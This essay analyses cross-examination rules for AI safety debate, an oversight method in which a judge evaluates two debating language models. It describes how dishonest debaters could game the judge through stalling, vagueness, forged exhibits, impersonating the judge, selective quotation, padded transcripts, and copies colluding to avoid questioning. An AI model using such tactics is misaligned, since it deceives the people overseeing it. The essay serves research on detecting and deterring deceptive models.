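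In policy debate, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, the four sessions of questioning take 12 minutes in total. Speeches take 52 minutes in high school and 60 in college, so questioning fills between a sixth and a fifth of the whole debate. In the same proportion, a debate with 600 words of speeches, like Carro and colleagues', would have about 120 to 140 words of questioning. A question and answer of 200 characters each come to about 70 words, so the judge would see two exhibits at most.

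The two formats also limit questions differently. In policy debate, questions and answers share one clock, so a speaker can use up the time with long answers, and the questioner must keep interrupting. A separate limit on each answer prevents this. Time limits have also led policy debaters to speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, and the post raises the possibility that models with a token budget would turn to similarly dense, unnatural language. Character limits encourage the same behavior. The judge may be unable to follow an answer that is precise but packed with symbols, so the examiner should be able to ask the copy for plain words.

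### One odd answer in ten tries

The limit on tries protects honest debaters because the examiner chooses which answers to present as evidence. Suppose a copy gives the same answer 90% of the time. The chance that ten tries all agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the examiner gets at least one different answer about 65% of the time. The table covers other cases, using invented rates. The last column describes a dishonest debater whose copies give one meaning 70% of the time and another 30%.

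| Tries | Honest copy, 99% consistent | Honest copy, 90% consistent | Dishonest copy, 70% consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | More than 99% |

Allowing fewer tries is the simplest remedy. Five tries separate the last two columns by 42 percentage points, compared with 32 for ten tries, and cost about half as much. But an honest copy that is consistent 90% of the time would still give an inconsistent answer in two examinations out of five.

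The limit also has to cover the whole debate. An examiner that asks five different questions ten times each gets 50 answers. If the copy gave its usual answer to each question 90% of the time, at least one of the 50 would be odd more than 99% of the time.

It works better for the program to run a fixed number of copies and report the full count of answers, because the examiner can then no longer present a rare slip as typical. If the judge treats three or more odd answers out of ten as a contradiction, the honest copy that is 90% consistent would reach that threshold 7% of the time, and the dishonest one 62% of the time. With 20 copies and a threshold of five odd answers, the figures are 4% and 76%. Running 20 copies costs little more than running ten if the program uses caching and the copies do little private reasoning.

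An honest copy will phrase a definition in several ways, so somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. A separate model could sort the answers by meaning, or the question could ask for a fixed form, such as <, > or = in the primes debate, so that a program can compare the answers directly.

A full count of the copy's answers also changes what the examiner needs to prove. In the proof by Barnes and colleagues, the copy gives one value slightly more than half the time, and the examiner shows one answer that contradicts the live debater. A full count would include that answer, but if the split is close to even, it would also include several that support the live debater. The judge then needs to know that an honest debater with a definite meaning in mind shouldn't give such evenly split answers.

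### Charging for questions

Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater that shows an exhibit gives up its own argument for that round, but it gives up nothing by asking questions in private, as in the primes debate. Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse a debate and so force a draw.

The December 2020 rules contain a remedy for a similar problem. At that time, when a debate split into branches, the program sometimes let the dishonest debater choose which one to follow. That debater could keep asking the same question and returning to it, and the debate would never reach a point that the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano solved this with recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will pay a small part of their score to continue:

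1. If neither will pay, the debate ends.
2. If one will pay, that debater chooses the branch.
3. If both will pay, the program picks one of them at random.

A debater with a strong argument left to make should find the penalty worth accepting, but one that is only stalling loses a little each time.

A point penalty for each question could also limit how many the examiner asks. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and showing the judge a contradiction raises the examiner's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If an honest copy gives the same answer 90% of the time, asking it again is worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 points on average. If a dishonest copy splits 70 to 30 between two answers, asking it again is worth 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points. A penalty of 0.05 points per try would make it not worthwhile to keep questioning an honest copy in the hope of a slip, but would leave real contradictions worth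 pursuing. The examiner would need about three tries on average to get the dishonest copy's rarer answer, losing about 0.17 points in penalties for a gain of 0.3.

In practice, a developer doesn't know the gain or the copy's consistency in advance, so they would have to tune the penalty by trial and error. The penalty must also apply to a debater that loses. If a loser's score can't fall below zero, the side that expects to lose can ask questions without penalty, and it has the most reason to keep asking in the hope of a useful answer.

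It is harder to decide who should get the points that a debater loses by asking questions. Giving them to the opponent keeps debate zero-sum, but a debater could then earn points by writing vague statements that its opponent has to ask about. If the points disappear instead, vagueness earns nothing, but the game is no longer zero-sum, and two copies of one model could learn to spare each other's scores by asking no questions. One way to avoid both problems is to give the points to the opponent but return them if the full count shows a contradiction. A vague debater then gains only if its copies agree on what it meant.

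Charging for the first question about a phrase would also penalize an honest debater for an ambiguity that its opponent created. A reasonable starting rule would allow one free question about each disputed phrase, put to exactly ten copies with every answer reported, and charge for anything beyond that.

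## How the judge is shown the questions and answers

In their 2020 rules, Barnes and colleagues let the examiner choose one question and answer to put into the transcript in place of its own argument. The judge doesn't see the other exchanges, so the questioning itself takes none of the judge's time.

The examiner can still raise objections, and will usually need to. For example, a judge who reads that "the iceberg's displacement" covers only the ice may not realise that this invalidates the step from displacement to the spill.

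Often the examiner won't need an exhibit. In the primes debate, the honest debater uses the private answer only to choose its objection. The exhibit becomes useful if the dishonest debater later claims that the range included 5.

### Three ways to display the answers

Showing the judge only the exchange that the examiner picks takes the least reading but is the easiest option to abuse. The judge sees that a copy gave this answer but not how often copies gave it, so a mistake that an honest debater makes once in ten tries can look like its settled view. A judge who knows that the examiner had ten answers to pick from may instead dismiss an answer that all ten copies gave.

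Showing every exchange avoids both mistakes but gives the judge much more to read. One question and ten answers, at 200 characters each, come to 2,200 characters, or about 370 words, while the two debaters' arguments and objections for a whole round come to at most 1,000 characters. Five questions asked ten times each would come to about 1,800 words, which would take the judge most of the ten minutes that Barnes and colleagues allow.

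A model judge reads faster than a human, but long transcripts cause problems for models too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-3.5-Turbo became a significantly less accurate judge when debates ran beyond two rounds, and GPT-4-Turbo favoured debaters with a 300-word target over those with a 100-word target. An examiner could exploit this by asking many harmless questions to lengthen its side of the transcript. A judge can also mistake honest answers for wavering if each one is worded differently.

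The third option is a tally. The program groups the answers by meaning, counts each group and shows one answer in full. The judge then has to trust the grouping, and the counts apply only to the question as worded. An examiner could try several wordings and show the judge the one with the most damaging tally.

| Display | What the judge could get wrong | Added reading for one question asked ten times |
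|---|---|---|
| Chosen exchange | How typical the answer is | About 70 words |
| Every exchange | Which answers matter, and whether different wordings are contradictions | About 370 words |
| Tally and one sample | Whether the grouping is fair, and whether other wordings gave other results | About 90 words |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these displays on a judge. The tally is the best starting point because it adds only about 20 words to the chosen exchange and shows how common the answer is. The program should draw the sample at random from the largest group. If the examiner wants to show a rarer answer, the program can add a sample from that answer's group, with the group's count.

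### What goes on the label

The 2020 rules require only the name of the debater whose copy answered. The judge needs several other facts to interpret an answer:

- **The statement in question, in full.** Copies may truthfully define the same word differently in different passages.
- **What the copy had read.** This tells the judge whether the copy had seen the disputed phrase, and whether it had seen an attack on it.
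- **How many times the examiner asked, and how many copies refused.**
- **How many other questions the examiner asked about the same statement.** This exposes an examiner that kept rewording a question until it got a useful tally.

The label should avoid terms such as "snapshot", which a judge may not know. An exhibit from the primes debate might look like this, with invented counts:

| Exhibit 1 | |
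|---|---|
| Statement | Debater B, round 2: "There are 2 primes that are between 5 and 10" |
| Question from debater A | What does "between 5 and 10" mean, using <, > and =? |
| Who answered | Ten separate copies of debater B |
| What they had read | Everything debater B had read when it wrote the statement, and nothing later |
| Answers | 9 copies: above 5, up to and including 10. 1 copy: from 5, up to and including 10. No refusals. |
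| Sample from the 9 | "between 5 and 10" means >5 and <=10 |
| Other questions about this statement | None |

The judge can infer from this that the range starts above 5 and reject the claim. The one odd answer is not evidence of dishonesty.

### Proving that an exhibit is real

The judge can't trust an exhibit if a debater can invent or edit it. Forgery is a realistic worry, since the model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge. The closest safeguard researchers have tried is the verified quotation, which they use in debates about a story the judge can't read. The debater puts each quotation between markers, and a program searches the story for it and labels it verified or unverified.

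Anthropic's 2023 update used a fairly strict search, so a quotation with a harmless copying error counted as unverified. Anthropic told the judge that unverified quotations were less trustworthy and not to trust any quotation without a label. Khan and colleagues used a more lenient search that ignored punctuation and capitalization, and told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They also encouraged debaters to point out when an opponent had offered no quotations.

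Anthropic's judge was right 73.1% of the time before training and 77.7% after, on questions it had not trained on. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time. Every debate used the labels, so these figures don't show how the labels affected accuracy.

Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring what the labels contribute. They compared debates that contained only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and the researchers kept the arguments only because a debate with both is more natural to read. However, the debates without quotations lacked the evidence as well as the labels, so isolating the labels' effect would require keeping the quotations and removing only the labels.

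Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, so the researchers revised the prompts to reduce this.

One of Anthropic's published transcripts shows how the labels can mislead. The question is where a character called Dan took another called Blote, and the right answer is a prison. Every quotation in the argument for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, is verified, including one in which Dan claims such a factory exists. The argument for the prison depends on a passage about a barred door, which the program labelled unverified. A judge who counted verified quotations would have chosen the factory.

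A program can certify an exhibit more reliably because it ran the copy and has the answer on file. The debater only needs to write "exhibit 1", and the program inserts the text, as it does with the numbered references that Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to trust. A few details still matter:

- The program should show the whole answer. A search for matching text would verify "the range includes 5" even if the copy wrote "I would not say the range includes 5".
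- When a debater quotes an exhibit in its own speech, the program should compare every character. Ignoring punctuation usually means deleting <, > and = as well, which would turn both ">5 and <=10" and ">=5 and <10" into "5 and 10".
- The program should delete any exhibit labels that debaters type themselves. For a model judge, it can also enclose real exhibits in a random code that it gives to the judge and removes from the debaters' transcripts.

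These steps prove that a copy wrote the answer, but not that the answer is typical. Khan and colleagues read the consultancies in which human judges had chosen wrongly. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted the story selectively and avoided the passages that would have proved them wrong. Selective quotation could mislead a judge even if every quotation were genuine, so an exhibit also needs the tally.

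### What to tell the judge

In the 2020 rules, the judge decides whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. In their detailed rules, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that "exactly one" debater is honest, but in a later passage they say "at least one". With "exactly one", a judge who found debater B's copies perfectly consistent might conclude that debater A was lying, even if both were honest about the phrase in question, a mistake that "at least one" avoids.

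The assumption is false whenever both debaters lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater should be honest, however the judge treats two liars. They are less sure about training, where both debaters may lie often and a judge that rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become less dishonest. One reader of their write-up thought the judge would usually catch the more blatant liar first, which would push training toward honesty. But the same reader expected a debater who was caught to argue that the point was irrelevant, so the outcome depends heavily on how judges treat contradictions on side issues.

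The judge also has to know what an exhibit proves. The following instructions are a proposal that nobody has tested:

1. A phrase means what its author's copies usually said it meant. Ignore any later definition from the debater.
2. One odd answer in ten is not a lie. Three or more are a reason for suspicion.
3. A contradiction counts only if it affects the claim in dispute.
4. If both debaters accept a claim, treat it as true.

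The last instruction comes from the 2020 rules. It is weaker for language models because two debaters with the same weights may share a mistake.

If a debater's copy evades a question about whether a claim is true, the debater can hardly rely on that claim, since the examiner can show the judge the reply. The judge should therefore disregard the claim, but the debater shouldn't lose the whole debate over it.

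When copies evade a question about what a phrase means, the judge needs a different rule, because it can't ignore the phrase and still assess the claim. It could adopt the reading that least helps the debater who wrote the phrase, as courts often do with an unclear contract. In the primes debate, the range would then leave out 5 when the judge checks the count and include it when the judge checks the addition, so the dishonest debater would lose either way. This rule would be harsh on an honest debater whose examiner asked a bad question, so the judge should apply it only if most copies also refused to answer an open question. A copy that rejects every reading offered but gives its own counts as having answered.

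**The right to reply.** The 2020 rules do not give the questioned side a separate reply to an exhibit, but it can respond in its objections. The benefit of a longer exchange may be small. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% when it read speeches by two models that had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was equally accurate whether each debater gave one speech or two.

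Still, a weak judge may side with whoever attacks last, so an exhibit should not be the last thing it reads. A reply of 200 characters adds only about 35 words. The debater could use it to admit a slip or explain why the difference doesn't matter, but not to offer a new definition.

### What the log should keep

Researchers also need to know afterwards how the judge reached its verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) describe a set of debates, published in July, for which they could not determine this. In each debate, two model judges discussed which of two responses was better for up to three rounds. The debates covered 419 examples designed to fool judges.

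When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. Pairs of similar ability gained between 0.5 and 5 points. But if the program could not find a verdict in a response, it recorded A in the first round and repeated the previous verdict in later rounds. It saved only the verdicts, not the full responses, so nobody can tell how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore do not treat the gains as evidence that discussion helped.

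Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, but the program can't read 40% of its first-round responses and records them as A, which is the correct answer half the time. Measured accuracy is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If the program can read every response in the next round, measured accuracy rises by 12 points to 80%, although the judge hasn't improved.

Cross-examination adds a second place for this error, because a program also has to read and sort the copies' answers. If it put every unreadable answer in the largest group, refusals would disappear from the tally. The log should therefore keep the following:

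| What to keep | What a researcher can then check |
|---|---|
| The snapshot, its hash, the model version and the settings | Whether the copy had the right context |
| The question as the examiner drafted it and as the copy received it | Whether the wording gave away the attack, or a rewriter changed the meaning |
| Every answer in full, including refusals and answers the examiner never used | Whether the exhibit was typical |
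| The group for each answer, and the rule or model that sorted it | Whether the tally is fair |
| The exact transcript that the judge read | Whether the verdict changes without the exhibit |
| The judge's full response to each reading, and whether the program found a verdict in it | Whether the verdict is the judge's own |

The exact transcript matters partly because model judges are sensitive to order. When Yang and colleagues swapped the two responses, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. To address this, Khan and colleagues had the judge read every debate twice, with the debaters in opposite positions. A program that does this with exhibits must also swap the names on the labels.

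Asking the same judge to vote repeatedly helps little, because it tends to repeat its errors. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. The log should still record each vote separately, so that a researcher can measure how often the judge repeats a mistake. If the program can't find a verdict in a response, it should record the verdict as missing and ask the judge again.
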